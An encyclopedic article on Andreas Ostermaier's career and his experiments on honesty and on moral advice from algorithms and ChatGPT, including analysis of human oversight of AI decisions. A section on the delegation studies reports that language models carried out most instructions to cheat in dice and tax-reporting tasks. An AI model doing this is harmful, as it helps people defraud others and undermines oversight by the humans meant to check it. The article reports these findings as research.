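# Andreas Ostermaier: his career and his experiments on moral advice from AI

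## Education, academic posts and early research on honesty

Andreas Ostermaier is a German accounting scholar who works in behavioural business ethics, the study, mostly through experiments, of what makes people in organisations act honestly or dishonestly. He is professor of Management Accounting at Kiel University and previously taught at the University of Southern Denmark and Zeppelin University. His experiments on moral advice from AI reached an audience beyond accounting. In these experiments, he, Sebastian Krügel and Matthias Uhl gave people moral advice from algorithms or the chatbot ChatGPT and measured how much it changed their judgments. Before that, he spent years studying how honestly managers report figures to their superiors.

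### Career

Before turning to accounting, Ostermaier studied at the University of Passau from 2001 to 2006 for the Diplom-Kulturwirt, a degree in business and cultural studies. Between 2003 and 2005 he also took a diploma in international relations at Strasbourg. He then went to Ludwig-Maximilians-Universität (LMU) in Munich, where he completed a Master of Business Research in 2009 and then a doctorate. These dates come from Coursalytics' *Andreas Ostermaier*, a profile in a commercial directory of executive courses. Zeppelin University (2024), in announcing his appointment there, lists the same universities in the same order but gives no years. The profile dates the doctorate to 2012, while the library record for *The business case for employee privacy*, the book based on his thesis, gives 2011. He may have finished the thesis in 2011 and received the degree in 2012.

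The thesis already dealt with a moral question about the workplace. Less privacy gives a company more control over its staff, so economic reasoning seems to favour surveillance, while employees claim privacy as a right. In *The Business Case for Employee Privacy*, Ostermaier (2013) asked whether the two sides conflict. He developed a questionnaire to measure employees' control over their surroundings, communication, personal information and the line between work and private life, and related this measure of privacy to motivation, creativity and job satisfaction. Employees who could get as much privacy as they wanted were more motivated and more satisfied with their jobs. Such a survey can show that privacy and satisfaction are correlated, but not which causes the other. Ostermaier later studied honesty in laboratory experiments, which can identify causes because researchers assign participants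 to conditions at random.

Ostermaier began his research on honesty at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), where he was an Akademischer Rat, a rank of academic civil servant, from 2012 to 2018. He also wrote his habilitation there, the German post-doctoral qualification for a professorship. According to Zeppelin University, it dealt with what influences honesty in corporate reporting, what undermines it and how to promote it. During these years he spent several months as a visiting researcher at Stanford. According to Coursalytics, the visit was in 2014, at the Graduate School of Business.

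He became assistant professor of accounting at the University of Southern Denmark in Odense in 2018 and associate professor in 2019. Jørgensen (2023) also introduces him as associate professor in *How does ChatGPT deal with moral dilemmas?*, published on the university's website in May 2023. While working there, he studied mathematics at LMU and earned a bachelor's degree, apparently in 2021.

On 22 August 2024 Zeppelin University announced Ostermaier's appointment to a new chair of sustainability accounting and controlling ("controlling" is the German term for internal accounting and management control). He said he took the post because corporate accounting could help companies in the transition to sustainability and the university offered good conditions for research on it. Christian-Albrechts-Universität zu Kiel names him as its professor of Management Accounting in an advertisement for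 two doctoral researchers with a closing date of 5 June 2026. The university wants research on the design of control and incentive systems, preferably with experiments or databases, and welcomes a link to digitalisation or sustainability. Ostermaier moved to Kiel between January 2025, when *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) still carried his Zeppelin address, and spring 2026. *Justification optional*, the 2026 article by Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, lists Kiel and Hohenheim among its affiliations.

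### Why an accounting scholar studies lying

Firms get much of their internal information from people who have a reason to misreport it. A plant manager, for example, knows what a new machine will cost, but head office does not and must rely on the manager's report to set the budget. If the manager reports 90 for a machine that costs 70, the manager keeps the surplus of 20, which accountants call slack. Head office can pay to check some of these figures afterwards, but hardly all of them. In standard economic theory, managers overstate their costs whenever they benefit from it. In experiments, many report honestly or overstate by less than they could, and much management accounting research examines when and why.

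Ostermaier did much of his work on this with Markus Brunner, a colleague at TUM. In *Sabotage in Capital Budgeting*, Brunner and Ostermaier (2019) studied what happens when a firm uses a hurdle to guard against lying. The owner sets the highest cost she will fund and rejects any investment that the manager reports above it. More than half of US and Canadian firms use hurdle rates of some kind. A hurdle limits slack, but a manager can take it as a sign of distrust and retaliate by reporting a cost above the hurdle for an investment whose real cost is below it. The firm then loses a profitable investment, and the manager loses money too. A manager who cared only about gain would never do this, because the most profitable report for any such investment is the hurdle itself, so sabotage in the laboratory suggests some other motive.

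To identify the motive, Brunner and Ostermaier let the owners choose whether to impose the hurdle in some conditions. In others, the hurdle came from outside, so managers had no reason to retaliate against the owner for distrusting them. They also required some managers to make a factual assertion about their costs when requesting a budget, which made any overstatement a lie. Because managers might also resent that a hurdle leaves the owner with more money than them, Brunner and Ostermaier kept this inequality the same in all conditions.

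Managers sabotaged investments to retaliate against owners for their distrust. They did so less when they had to assert facts, because they were reluctant to lie and this reluctance also weakened their wish to retaliate. Where owners had chosen the hurdle and managers had to assert their costs, managers still sabotaged 11.12 per cent of the investments they could have sabotaged, close to the 13.14 per cent in data from an earlier experiment by Rankin and colleagues with a similar set-up. In his sole-authored conference paper *Reciprocity and honesty in capital budgeting* (2016), Ostermaier had already derived this pattern from a formal model and tested it in the laboratory.

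In rounds without a hurdle, however, managers who had to assert facts created more slack than those who did not, which fits the overall account less well. Brunner and Ostermaier suggest that honesty under the hurdle had often left these managers with the smaller share, and that they made up for it once they could. This is plausible, but the explanation was devised after the result was known.

A second paper, Ostermaier and Brunner's *Peer influence on managerial honesty*, examined the influence of colleagues rather than superiors. In the experiment, each firm had an owner and two managers, who reported their costs. Under full transparency, each manager saw the other's report and true cost, while under partial transparency they saw only the report. (In Ostermaier's work on AI, transparency instead means telling users that an advisor is a machine, or what its advice is based on.) Managers picked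 up dishonesty from each other more readily than honesty, especially when a colleague's report was higher than they had expected. Partial transparency made this worse, because a manager who sees a high report without the true cost can assume that the colleague is cheating, and cheat as well.

### The dice experiment

The experiment closest to the later research on AI also centres on expectations about other people, although it does not involve a firm. In *Spot on for liars!*, Ostermaier and Uhl (2017) tested the belief that people are more honest when others are watching. This belief underlies a common rule of thumb, which is to ask whether you would want to see your conduct reported in the newspaper.

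They recruited 130 students at TUM, in sessions of thirteen. Each student sat in a separate booth, rolled a six-sided die and typed in the result of the first roll. They earned €2 per point reported. Nobody else saw the die, so nobody could catch an individual liar. But honest reports of a fair die average 3.5, so a clearly higher group average means that some people lied.

Before rolling, the students guessed what the other twelve in their session would report on average. A guess earned €12 if it was within 0.1 of the actual average and €2 if it was more than 0.5 away. The instructions included a reminder that the average would be 3.5 if each number came up equally often. A coin toss decided whether a student received money for the guess or for the report, so students could do little to hedge one against the other.

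Half of the students, 65, reported their number in private and went straight on to some final questions. The other 65, in the public condition, first had to stand up, face one another and call out their number. An experimenter made sure that they called out the number they had typed, so nobody could change it after hearing the others. The listeners might well have wondered whether a six was true, but they had no way of checking.

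The final questions began with the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people and someone can divert it to a track where it will kill one. Ostermaier and Uhl classed students who thought the diversion permissible as outcome-minded, meaning that they judge acts by their results. They classed those who thought it impermissible as rule-minded, meaning that they judge acts by whether they keep to a rule. For example, an outcome-minded pedestrian is willing to cross at a red light unless there are children around who might copy him, while a rule-minded one waits because it is the law. By this test, 78 students were outcome-minded and 52 were rule-minded, and each group was split equally between the two conditions.

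| Mindset and condition | Students | Average report | Report minus own guess about the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-minded, private | 39 | 5.13 | +0.96 |
| Outcome-minded, public | 39 | 4.21 | −0.02 |
| Rule-minded, private | 26 | 4.58 | +0.37 |
| Rule-minded, public | 26 | 4.65 | +0.32 |

Overall, the average report fell from 4.91 in private to 4.38 in public (p = 0.027), so people were more honest in front of others. This drop came entirely from the outcome-minded students, whose reports fell by almost a full point (p = 0.003), while those of the rule-minded students hardly changed (p = 0.835). Across both conditions, the two groups lied to about the same extent, with average reports of 4.62 and 4.67. The average was significantly above 3.5 in every cell of the table.

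The expectations in the last column explain the drop. Students in both conditions expected the others to lie somewhat and report a little over 4 on average. In private, the outcome-minded students reported 5.13 while expecting about 4.17 from everyone else, so they greatly underestimated how much people like them lie when unobserved. In public, they reported almost exactly what they expected others to report. Scrutiny made them conform to that expectation, and because it underestimated lying, conforming made them more honest. Ostermaier and Uhl call this a self-fulfilling prophecy.

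They also recognize that where people underestimate others' honesty, the same pressure to conform could make public reports less honest than private ones. The experiment did not test this, but one would expect it from the mechanism, and it makes the main result much less reassuring.

Ostermaier and Uhl give the average expectation as 4.18 in public and 4.27 in private. These two numbers were probably swapped, because subtracting the average gap from the average report gives roughly the reverse, 4.27 in public and 4.19 in private. The difference is far from significant, so a swap would not affect the result.

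The evidence for a difference between mindsets is weaker than the rest. The test of whether outcome-minded students responded more to scrutiny than rule-minded students gives p = 0.038, with only 26 rule-minded students in each condition. Ostermaier and Uhl classified the students by a single yes-or-no question, which the students answered after making their reports, so their behaviour could have influenced their answers. The split was identical in both conditions, which suggests that at least the public announcement did not influence them. Ostermaier and Uhl also note that students stated their expectations only once, before rolling, and could not revise them. The experiment therefore cannot show where the false expectations came from or how long they would have lasted.

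### From honesty to advice

In 2017 Ostermaier and Uhl were both at TUM, Ostermaier in the School of Management and Uhl in the School of Governance. They kept working together after Ostermaier left for Denmark. In *Performance evaluation and creativity*, Ostermaier and Uhl (2020) returned to creativity at work, a theme of Ostermaier's doctoral thesis, and to the accounting question of how to evaluate performance that should be both original and useful. Krügel then joined them for the research on AI, which began in 2021 with experiments on advice from algorithms. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) presented their first results on ChatGPT in January 2023, in *The moral authority of ChatGPT*. By then Krügel and Uhl were at the Technische Hochschule Ingolstadt, a university of applied sciences in Bavaria. Both later moved to the University of Hohenheim in Stuttgart.

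The Bavarian Research Institute for Digital Transformation (bidt) partly funded the ChatGPT study. According to bidt's page *ChatGPT and the influence on moral judgement*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl carried it out within "Ethics of Digitization", a junior research group funded by the institute. The page wrongly places Ostermaier in Ingolstadt with the other two; he signed the study from Southern Denmark. The funding therefore probably came through Krügel and Uhl. Ostermaier probably also came to AI through them, since their research group worked on digital ethics and his own posts were all in accounting. This is an inference from addresses and funding, not his own account.

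Both the honesty experiments and the AI experiments assign people at random to situations that differ in one or two respects and compare what they do. In the budgeting and dice studies, people were influenced by a superior, a colleague or a roomful of fellow students, while in the later work the influence comes from a human or machine advisor. In slides for a September seminar, Ostermaier, Uhl and Krügel (2023) described one such comparison, between an impartial human advisor and an algorithm that drew its advice from convicted criminals.

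Ostermaier's interest in how badly people judge themselves and others also continued in his work on AI. In the 2017 dice study, outcome-minded students thought other people were more honest than they themselves proved to be in private. Ostermaier told Jørgensen that ChatGPT users think they are in control while the chatbot influences their judgments and decisions. In both lines of work, he and his co-authors are also skeptical of openness as a remedy. Ostermaier and Uhl used the dice study to challenge what they called "the common faith in public scrutiny", and in the peer-influence paper he and his co-authors warned firms that partly opening their books can spread dishonesty. Six years after the dice study, Krügel and colleagues wrote that transparency about AI "is often touted but seems ineffective". The earlier results do not directly support the later ones, because hearing a colleague's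 number is different from learning that an advisor is a chatbot.

The trolley problem also appears in both the 2017 dice experiment and the ChatGPT studies, but for different purposes. The 2017 experiment used it to classify participants, on the assumption that an answer reveals a fairly settled way of thinking about right and wrong. In the ChatGPT studies, the chatbot's advice is meant to shift people's answers to it. If a few lines from a chatbot can do that, a single trolley question is a less reliable guide to anyone's mindset than the dice experiment required.

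## Experiments on algorithms as moral advisors and on human oversight

Official guidelines on AI commonly assume that people will use AI only if they trust it, and will trust it only if it deserves trust. The European Commission's 2019 guidelines also rely on a human in the loop, a person who reviews or makes the final decision that a machine has prepared. This safeguard works only if the person notices bad advice and rejects it. In *Zombies in the Loop?*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2022) tested whether people do so when an algorithm gives them moral advice.

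Earlier studies of how people respond to advice from algorithms had mixed results. Dietvorst and colleagues coined the term algorithm aversion in 2015, after finding that people lost confidence in an algorithm more readily than in a person once they had seen it make mistakes. In 2019 Logg and colleagues found the opposite, algorithm appreciation, with people giving more weight to an estimate from an algorithm than to one from another person. Both teams studied factual estimates. People can seldom check moral advice against the facts as they can an estimate, so they have less opportunity to lose confidence in it.

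### The choice between a friend and a stranger

In March 2021 Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl recruited 2,017 US residents through the online platform CloudResearch and paid them $1.25 each for about five minutes. Following their preregistered plan, they analysed only the 1,593 participants who answered a comprehension question correctly.

Each participant imagined being a recruiter, a prosecutor or a health official. The recruiter has to choose between a friend and a stranger for a job, and finds the stranger more suitable but feels an obligation to the friend. The prosecutor must decide which of two suspicious financial firms to raid, and a friend runs one of them. The health official can give the next place on the waiting list for a kidney to a friend or to a stranger. An advisor then called it acceptable or unacceptable to favour the friend. No real AI was involved, and the survey software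 picked the answer at random. Participants were told that nobody would learn whether they had followed the advice, so that they would not feel monitored.

Participants answered on a slider from 0 (deciding for the friend) to 100 (deciding for the stranger). An advisor's influence is the average answer of people it advised against the friend minus the average answer of people it advised in the friend's favour. If everyone had ignored the advice, the two averages would have differed only by chance.

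Participants read a different description of the advisor in each study. In study 1, the algorithm imitated decisions based on the judgments of impartial human advisors, and a comparison group received the same advice from an impartial person. In study 2, the algorithm was a black box, and participants read that the basis of its advice was unknown. In study 3, the algorithm imitated convicted criminals, and a comparison group received advice from a convict.

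| Advisor | People | Average after advice against the friend | Average after advice for the friend | Difference | Share choosing the friend, by advice against / for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: algorithm copying impartial advisors | 323 | 69.21 | 56.46 | 12.75 | 20% / 34% |
| Study 1: impartial person | 310 | 67.74 | 51.71 | 16.03 | 23% / 43% |
| Study 2: black-box algorithm | 309 | 70.17 | 59.16 | 11.01 | 21% / 32% |
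| Study 3: algorithm copying convicts | 321 | 71.16 | 53.64 | 17.52 | 15% / 36% |
| Study 3: convict | 330 | 64.38 | 62.79 | 1.59 | 28% / 27% |

The averages come from regressions that allow for differences between the three scenarios. In study 1, for example, the average leaning towards the stranger was 69.21 when the algorithm advised against the friend. Advice for the friend lowered this by 12.75 points, to 56.46. The same advice from a person lowered it by 16.03 points, from 67.74 to 51.71. The person had slightly more influence, but the gap was 3.39 points in a regression on both groups together, with a standard error of 5.13, so it could easily be due to chance.

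To see whether the advice would also change decisions, Krügel and colleagues counted every answer below 50 as a choice of the friend. Advice from the algorithm in study 1 raised the share choosing the friend from 20 to 34 per cent, and advice from the impartial person raised it from 23 to 43 per cent. Most participants sided with the stranger whatever the advice.

Hiding the basis of the advice made little difference. The black-box algorithm still moved the average by 11 points, although its effect on the share choosing the friend narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.058). In the kidney scenario, its advice had hardly any effect. Krügel and colleagues suspect motivated reasoning, which means interpreting information to suit the conclusion one wants. Advice relieves the burden of choosing between friendship and duty, so participants may have assumed that the algorithm was sound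 because it was convenient to do so.

Participants disregarded the human convict's advice, as the researchers had expected. But an algorithm that copied convicts moved them by 17.52 points, about as much as the impartial person did in study 1. They had read information that should have put them off, as similar information did with the human convict.

### How far the results support overtrust

Krügel and colleagues conclude that people trust AI too much rather than too little. This conclusion depends partly on their claim that the algorithms had about the same influence as an impartial person, which a non-significant difference cannot establish. For study 1, a 95 per cent confidence interval calculated from the published figures runs from about 7 points more influence for the algorithm to about 13 points less, so considerable algorithm aversion remains possible. In places, they are more careful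 and say only that the results do not reject equal influence. The evidence that the algorithms had some influence is much firmer, since the effect on the average was significant at the 1 per cent level in all three studies.

The comparison between the convict and the algorithm copying convicts does not have this weakness. Their influence differs by 15.89 points, with a standard error of 4.92, which is far more than chance would normally produce. But the researchers ran all the conditions with the algorithm first and those with the human convict afterwards, and randomised only within each run, so people were not randomly assigned between the two advisors. Men made up 35 and 46 per cent of the two algorithm conditions, but 60 and 67 per cent of the two convict conditions.

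When Krügel and colleagues controlled for sex, age and several attitudes, the difference in influence shrank only to 14.18 points and remained significant. Their regression adjusts for the fact that men leaned less towards the stranger. It does not adjust for the possibility that men respond less to advice, or for unmeasured differences. Recruitment probably does not explain the result, but repeating the experiment with full randomisation would be more useful than adding statistical controls.

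The choices were also hypothetical, with no real job or kidney at stake. A participant who has no actual friend to consider may give way to advice more easily than a recruiter would. Participants may also have assumed that an employer would install an algorithm that copied criminals only if it gave sensible advice. If so, their reliance on it would reflect a perhaps mistaken inference about employers rather than blind faith in machines.

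After the main question, participants said whether they would have judged differently without the advice, and whether most other participants would have. Depending on the condition, 21 to 26 per cent said they would have, and 51 to 60 per cent said most others would have. Krügel and colleagues see a potential for self-deception, in which people believe that decisions they have largely taken over from a machine are their own. But participants may have been roughly right about themselves and overestimated the influence on others. Leaving aside the human convict, the change of advice shifted the share choosing the friend by 11 to 21 percentage points, close to the proportion who admitted to being influenced. The comparison is crude because a "different judgment" could also mean a small move of the slider, and because the experiment had no group without advice.

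### The person as a check on the machine

Besides following bad advice without much thought, people overseeing a machine may recognize that its decision is unfair and let it stand because they profit from it. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) examined this in *Algorithms as partners in crime*, using a version of the power-to-take game. Player B demands part of a sum of 10 and Player A keeps the rest, so a larger demand is more selfish.

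The researchers then added a second demand, made by an algorithm or by another person, and let the lower of the two count. If Player B demands x and the second demand is y, B receives the smaller of x and y, and A keeps the rest. Each demand can therefore correct the other downwards but never upwards. Ostermaier, Uhl and Krügel (2023), in *AI-Powered Moral Advisors*, their seminar slides, show two orders of play with an algorithm:

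- **The machine checks the person.** Player B states a demand without knowing the algorithm's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that B demands 8 and the algorithm 5. The lower figure counts, so B receives 5 and A keeps 5.
- **The person checks the machine.** The algorithm's demand comes first and Player B knows it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it is 8. If B thinks an equal split is fair, B can demand 5 and leave 5 for A. If B demands 8 or more, B receives 8 and A keeps 2.

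In the first order, Player B demanded about as much when an algorithm was the check as when another person was. In the second order, B demanded more after learning that the algorithm would not stop them. People took advantage of the algorithm's greedy decision when they could have corrected it, which is why the title calls the algorithms partners in crime.

Krügel and colleagues therefore favour having the person decide and the machine correct the decision. Under the game's rule, a machine that checks a person can only lower the amount taken from Player A. Its presence also does not tempt the person to take more. When the person is the check, A's protection depends on someone voluntarily giving up money.

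However, a machine protects Player A only if it is designed to make a modest demand. The favourable result also comes from players who did not know whether the algorithm would restrain them, whereas employees who work with the same system every day would learn how strict it is. The second order of play suggests how they would respond if they found it lax.

It is also uncertain whether people act this way because the demand comes from a machine. In the comparisons on the slides, Player B never has the chance to correct a greedy demand by another person. People might exploit a greedy colleague just as readily as a greedy algorithm, in which case the experiment would show a weakness of human oversight in general.

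Human oversight can fall short even without a moral temptation. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) found that people were 7 percentage points more likely to prefer an algorithm if they could monitor and adjust its recommendations. But they were less likely to intervene when the recommendations were least accurate, so human involvement made the decisions worse.

### Stated trust and measured influence

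*Zombies in the Loop?* seems to conflict with a later British study, *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025), which found a clear aversion to moral advice from AI in four experiments with 2,604 people. In the first, 1,008 participants read dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several, such as smothering a crying baby to keep soldiers from finding a group in hiding. They gave their own view and then read a recommendation from an advisor described as either a human expert or an AI.

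The AI and human advisors gave the same recommendations, but participants rated the AI as less trustworthy. They were less willing to rely on it in future and would blame someone more for following it. Even those who agreed with the AI's recommendation thought its next one was less likely to suit them than a human advisor's. Part of the reason may be that many people expect an AI to favour sacrificing someone for the greater good, and people generally trusted advisors less when they recommended this. In the last experiment, with 377 participants, 48.5 per cent picked the advisor who always favoured the sacrifice as the one most likely to be an AI.

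Myers and Everett asked people how much they trusted an advisor, while Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl measured how much advice changed people's answers. They called the result trust, but did not ask how trustworthy the algorithm seemed. The two measures can differ because a person can think poorly of an advisor and still be swayed by it. Myers and Everett's participants gave their own judgment before reading the advice, so the study could not show whether the advice would have changed it. Myers and Everett call for research on how people actually use such advice.

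Both findings can therefore be true, and "trust" in the title of the 2022 paper is best read as "follow". The countries and the dilemmas also differed, and participants in the British study rated AI lower than people but still above the midpoint of the scale, so they did not reject it. If both results hold, surveys of trust are a poor guide to how much influence AI advisors have, and people who give them low ratings would still be open to that influence.

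People also act differently from what they say when they can hand over a moral decision altogether. In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) let participants choose between two donations, one paying for a mosquito net for one child and the other for vitamin A for seven children, and paid out one donation in ten. Participants could also leave the choice to an AI or, in another version of the experiment, to another participant. Most decided for themselves. Among 800 participants, mostly students, 17 per cent delegated to the AI and 6.75 per cent to a person. In larger samples from Germany and the United States, the figures were 27.8 and 18.3 per cent.

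The larger samples also allow a comparison of real and hypothetical choices, which helps in judging the 2022 experiments. When the donation was real, 29.7 per cent delegated to the AI and 15.9 per cent to a person, compared with 25.9 and 20.7 per cent when it was imaginary. The preference for the AI was much stronger when the donation was real. Delegating is different from taking advice, but this result does not support the hope that people become warier of machines when their choices matter.

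Hüholt and Szech also found that people rated AI's ability to make moral decisions more highly when they faced a real decision that they could delegate to an AI. The difference was small, 2.81 against 2.63 on a five-point scale, but it fits the motivated reasoning that Krügel and colleagues had suggested for the black-box algorithm.

### Delegating dishonesty to AI

In the power-to-take game, people profited from a bad decision that a machine had already made. In more recent experiments, people could cause such a decision themselves. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) used a task similar to the dice experiment that Ostermaier and Uhl had run at TUM, but with ten rolls, each paying one cent per point reported.

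When people reported the rolls themselves, about 95 per cent were honest. Others had a machine report for them, and their honesty depended on how they instructed it. About 75 per cent chose honest rules when they had to specify a report for each possible roll, and about half chose honest data when they picked a set of examples to train the machine. Only about 15 per cent were honest when they just had to set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". Köbis and colleagues explain these differences by the moral cost of lying, which is lower for people who can avoid telling the machine exactly what to do.

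In further experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a human agent or a language model. In the dice task they did not ask for significantly more cheating from machines than from people, and in a task about declaring income for tax the difference was small. But human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money, while the language models carried out about 95 per cent in the dice task and 60 per cent in the tax task. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the rates may not apply to current systems. The findings about the people giving instructions do not depend on the model in the same way, because the first experiments used simple programs.

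These results add to the case against relying on human oversight, since here the person in charge is the source of the dishonesty. They also complicate the recommendation to let the person decide and have the machine correct the decision, because a machine that carries out almost any instruction to cheat doesn't correct anything. For this to work, the machine must be able to overrule the person, as it could in the game under the rule about the lower demand.

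In *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation* (2025), Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues tested whether people cheat less when they can see exactly what the machine would do. The 788 participants used the dial from the earlier study, and some could preview the reports that each of its seven settings would produce. These participants tried out many more settings than the others, 7.5 on average against 2.8, but chose about the same amount of cheating. Changing the labels at the two ends of the dial from "accuracy" and "profit" to "honesty" and "cheating" lowered the average setting from 4.80 to 3.56, where 1 meant full honesty and 7 the maximum of cheating. A fifth of the participants with the new labels still turned the dial all the way to "maximize cheating".

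## Experiments on ChatGPT's moral advice

The algorithms in the 2021 advice experiments only told participants which choice was acceptable. A chatbot can also argue for its advice, and users might find the arguments persuasive or see that they are shallow. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl tested which happens. They collected answers from ChatGPT two weeks after its release and showed them to people.

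The answers concerned the trolley problem, which moral philosophers have debated since the 1960s. In the switch case, which the dice experiment also used, diverting the trolley kills one person instead of five. In the bridge case, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Utilitarians, who judge acts by their results, tend to accept the sacrifice in both cases, since five lives outweigh one. Followers of Kant object to pushing the stranger because it uses a person as a means, but their view of the switch is less clear. Most people approve of diverting the trolley and disapprove of pushing the man.

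### The 2023 study

On 14 December 2022, Krügel and colleagues repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, varying the wording and starting a new conversation each time. ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. The researchers did not measure how often it took each side. Because they varied the wording, it is unclear how much the answers depended on wording and how much on chance. Either way, two users with the same question could get opposite advice.

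They kept three answers that argued for the sacrifice and three that argued against it, and a week later ran an experiment with 1,851 US residents. Each subject read either the switch or the bridge case and one of the six answers. Some were told that the answer came from ChatGPT, "an AI-powered chatbot, which uses deep learning to talk like a human". Others were told that it came from a moral advisor, with no mention of ChatGPT. The experiment had 24 conditions, which combined two dilemmas, two directions of advice, two sources and three versions of each text.

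Subjects then judged whether the sacrifice was right. Afterwards, they answered two multiple-choice questions about who had advised them and what the advice was. Krügel and colleagues analysed only the 767 people, or 41 per cent, who answered both correctly, as they had preregistered.

In the bridge case, 63 per cent of participants approved of pushing the stranger when given ChatGPT's argument for it, and 25 per cent when given its argument against it. With the moral advisor, the figures were 72 and 17 per cent. The majority judgment therefore matched the advice in both groups. Advice also influenced judgments in the switch case, and the effect was about the same for both sources (p = 0.622). The percentages come from the preprint of the follow-up study, *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*.

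Eighty per cent of subjects said they would have judged the same without the advice. Krügel and colleagues could check this because they had assigned the advice at random, so without it the groups should have judged about alike. If subjects could discount the advice correctly, the judgments they believed they would have made without it should not depend on which advice they had read. But these hypothetical judgments still differed with the advice in both dilemmas and for both sources. Only 67 per cent of subjects believed that the other participants would have judged the same without advice, and 79 per cent considered themselves more ethical than the others.

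The 20 per cent who admitted to being influenced could almost have accounted for ChatGPT's effect in the bridge case. If a fifth of each group had taken back a judgment that followed the advice, the shares would have moved from 63 to 43 per cent and from 25 to 45 per cent, nearly closing the gap. The gap did not close, so some of those who said they would have judged differently had probably gone against the advice or answered carelessly. People therefore seem to be poor at telling whether advice has swayed them, even if many suspect that it can.

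### Weaknesses of the 2023 study

The most serious problem is that the study excluded 59 per cent of its subjects based on questions they answered after receiving the advice. Subjects who followed the advice probably remembered it better than those who ignored it, so the exclusions may have exaggerated its influence. They may also have made the groups less comparable, if one of the two advisors was easier to identify than the other. However, people who never read the advice cannot reveal its influence, and the researchers preregistered the exclusion criteria, so they did not choose them to suit the results. Even if every excluded subject had ignored the advice, ChatGPT's effect of 38 points in the bridge case would still be about 16 points in the full sample, assuming similar exclusion rates in all groups.

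A second problem is that Krügel and colleagues call the effects of the two advisors "almost the same", although in the bridge case the moral advisor moved approval by 55 points and ChatGPT by 38. The difference narrowly misses significance (p = 0.054). With about 96 people in each group, its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly zero to 35 points. Knowing that the advice came from a chatbot may therefore have made no difference, or it may have removed more than half of the influence. The experiment supports the claim that disclosure does not fully protect users, but it does not establish that disclosure has no effect.

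The disclosure also gave participants little information about the chatbot. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre pointed out that the study does not report how much participants knew about how ChatGPT produces its answers. Learning that the chatbot could have argued the opposite a minute later might have put off more people than learning that it talks like a human.

Krügel and colleagues also strengthened their conclusion between versions. In the abstract of the January 2023 preprint, they wrote that ChatGPT "threatens to corrupt" users' judgment, but in the journal abstract they wrote that it "corrupts" it. The journal article's discussion section keeps the milder wording, which fits the evidence better. Opposite advice led to opposite judgments, so a user's judgment could depend on which answer ChatGPT happened to give. But the trolley problem has no agreed solution, so there is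 no standard for calling the resulting judgments worse. The experiment also had no group without advice, so it cannot show how people would have judged on their own.

### A Japanese extension

Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, added a group that received no advice. In January 2024, 50.5 per cent of this group of 111 people in Japan approved of the sacrifice in the switch case and 22.5 per cent in the bridge case. The following month, 1,814 others each faced one decision with advice written by GPT-4, a later OpenAI model. Ikeda attributed the advice either to ChatGPT or to an expert. The decisions were the two trolley cases, a choice between 90,000 yen now and 100,000 yen in a year, and a choice between a male surgeon with 20 years of experience and a female surgeon with 30.

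Advice moved judgments in both directions in the switch case but had no significant effect in the bridge case (p = 0.306), which contradicts the American result. Ikeda suggests that the conflict was found only because the study included a group without advice. But Krügel and colleagues compared advice for the sacrifice with advice against it, and Ikeda's data allow the same comparison without that group. With about 113 people in each group, a gap as large as the American one would very likely have been detected. Ikeda also suggests that logical arguments do little to overcome the horror of pushing someone, or that Japanese participants resist such arguments more. Both explanations are possible but untested.

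In the money task, advice influenced choices except when ChatGPT recommended taking the smaller sum immediately. In the surgeon task, 21.6 per cent chose the man without advice. Advice in favour of the man raised that share, whether it came from ChatGPT or experts. Advice in favour of the woman changed little, since nearly four fifths already preferred her, which left little room for an increase. A tendency to doubt one's own decisions predicted who changed their answer, whether the advice came from ChatGPT or experts, but trust in AI did not.

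In these comparisons, Ikeda did not assign people at random to advice or no advice, because the 111 came from an earlier survey in which they answered all the tasks in a row. Ikeda also used only one text for each recommendation, so a result may depend on that particular text. The analysis of who changed their answer relies on what people said they would have chosen without advice, which the 2023 study gives reason to doubt.

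### Advice with and without arguments

ChatGPT has no obvious claim to moral authority, but it can produce plausible arguments. If those arguments explain its influence, its advice should have less effect without them. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl tested this prediction in May 2023 with 1,269 subjects. Each subject read a recommendation on a trolley dilemma, either with or without a short argument, and the source was again either ChatGPT or a moral advisor. The preprint appeared in January 2025, and the journal *AI and Ethics* published the study in 2026 as *Justification optional*.

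Including an argument with the advice made no detectable difference. In the four combinations of source and form, the shares of participants who approved of the sacrifice after advice for and against it were 75 and 18 per cent, 78 and 19, 70 and 27, and 77 and 23. The advice therefore shifted approval by 43 to 59 percentage points, with or without reasons and whether it seemed to come from a machine or a person.

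Krügel and colleagues propose that advice offers an easy way out of a dilemma. They also asked subjects how plausible they found the advice and how much authority they saw in the advisor. They interpret the ratings as after-the-fact justification, meaning that people adopt the recommendation first and then credit it with qualities that would have been good reasons to adopt it. But people could also follow advice because they find it plausible, and the ratings alone are not enough to determine which comes first. The journal version is more cautious on these points than the preprint. It proposes that advice "might" offer an escape, and its title replaces "drives" with "can still influence" to describe the effect on judgments.

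Other explanations fit the same percentages without assuming that subjects wanted to escape the dilemma. The argument for sacrificing one life to save five is so simple that subjects can supply it themselves when the advice gives no reasons. They may also have assumed that the survey showed them advice because they were supposed to use it.

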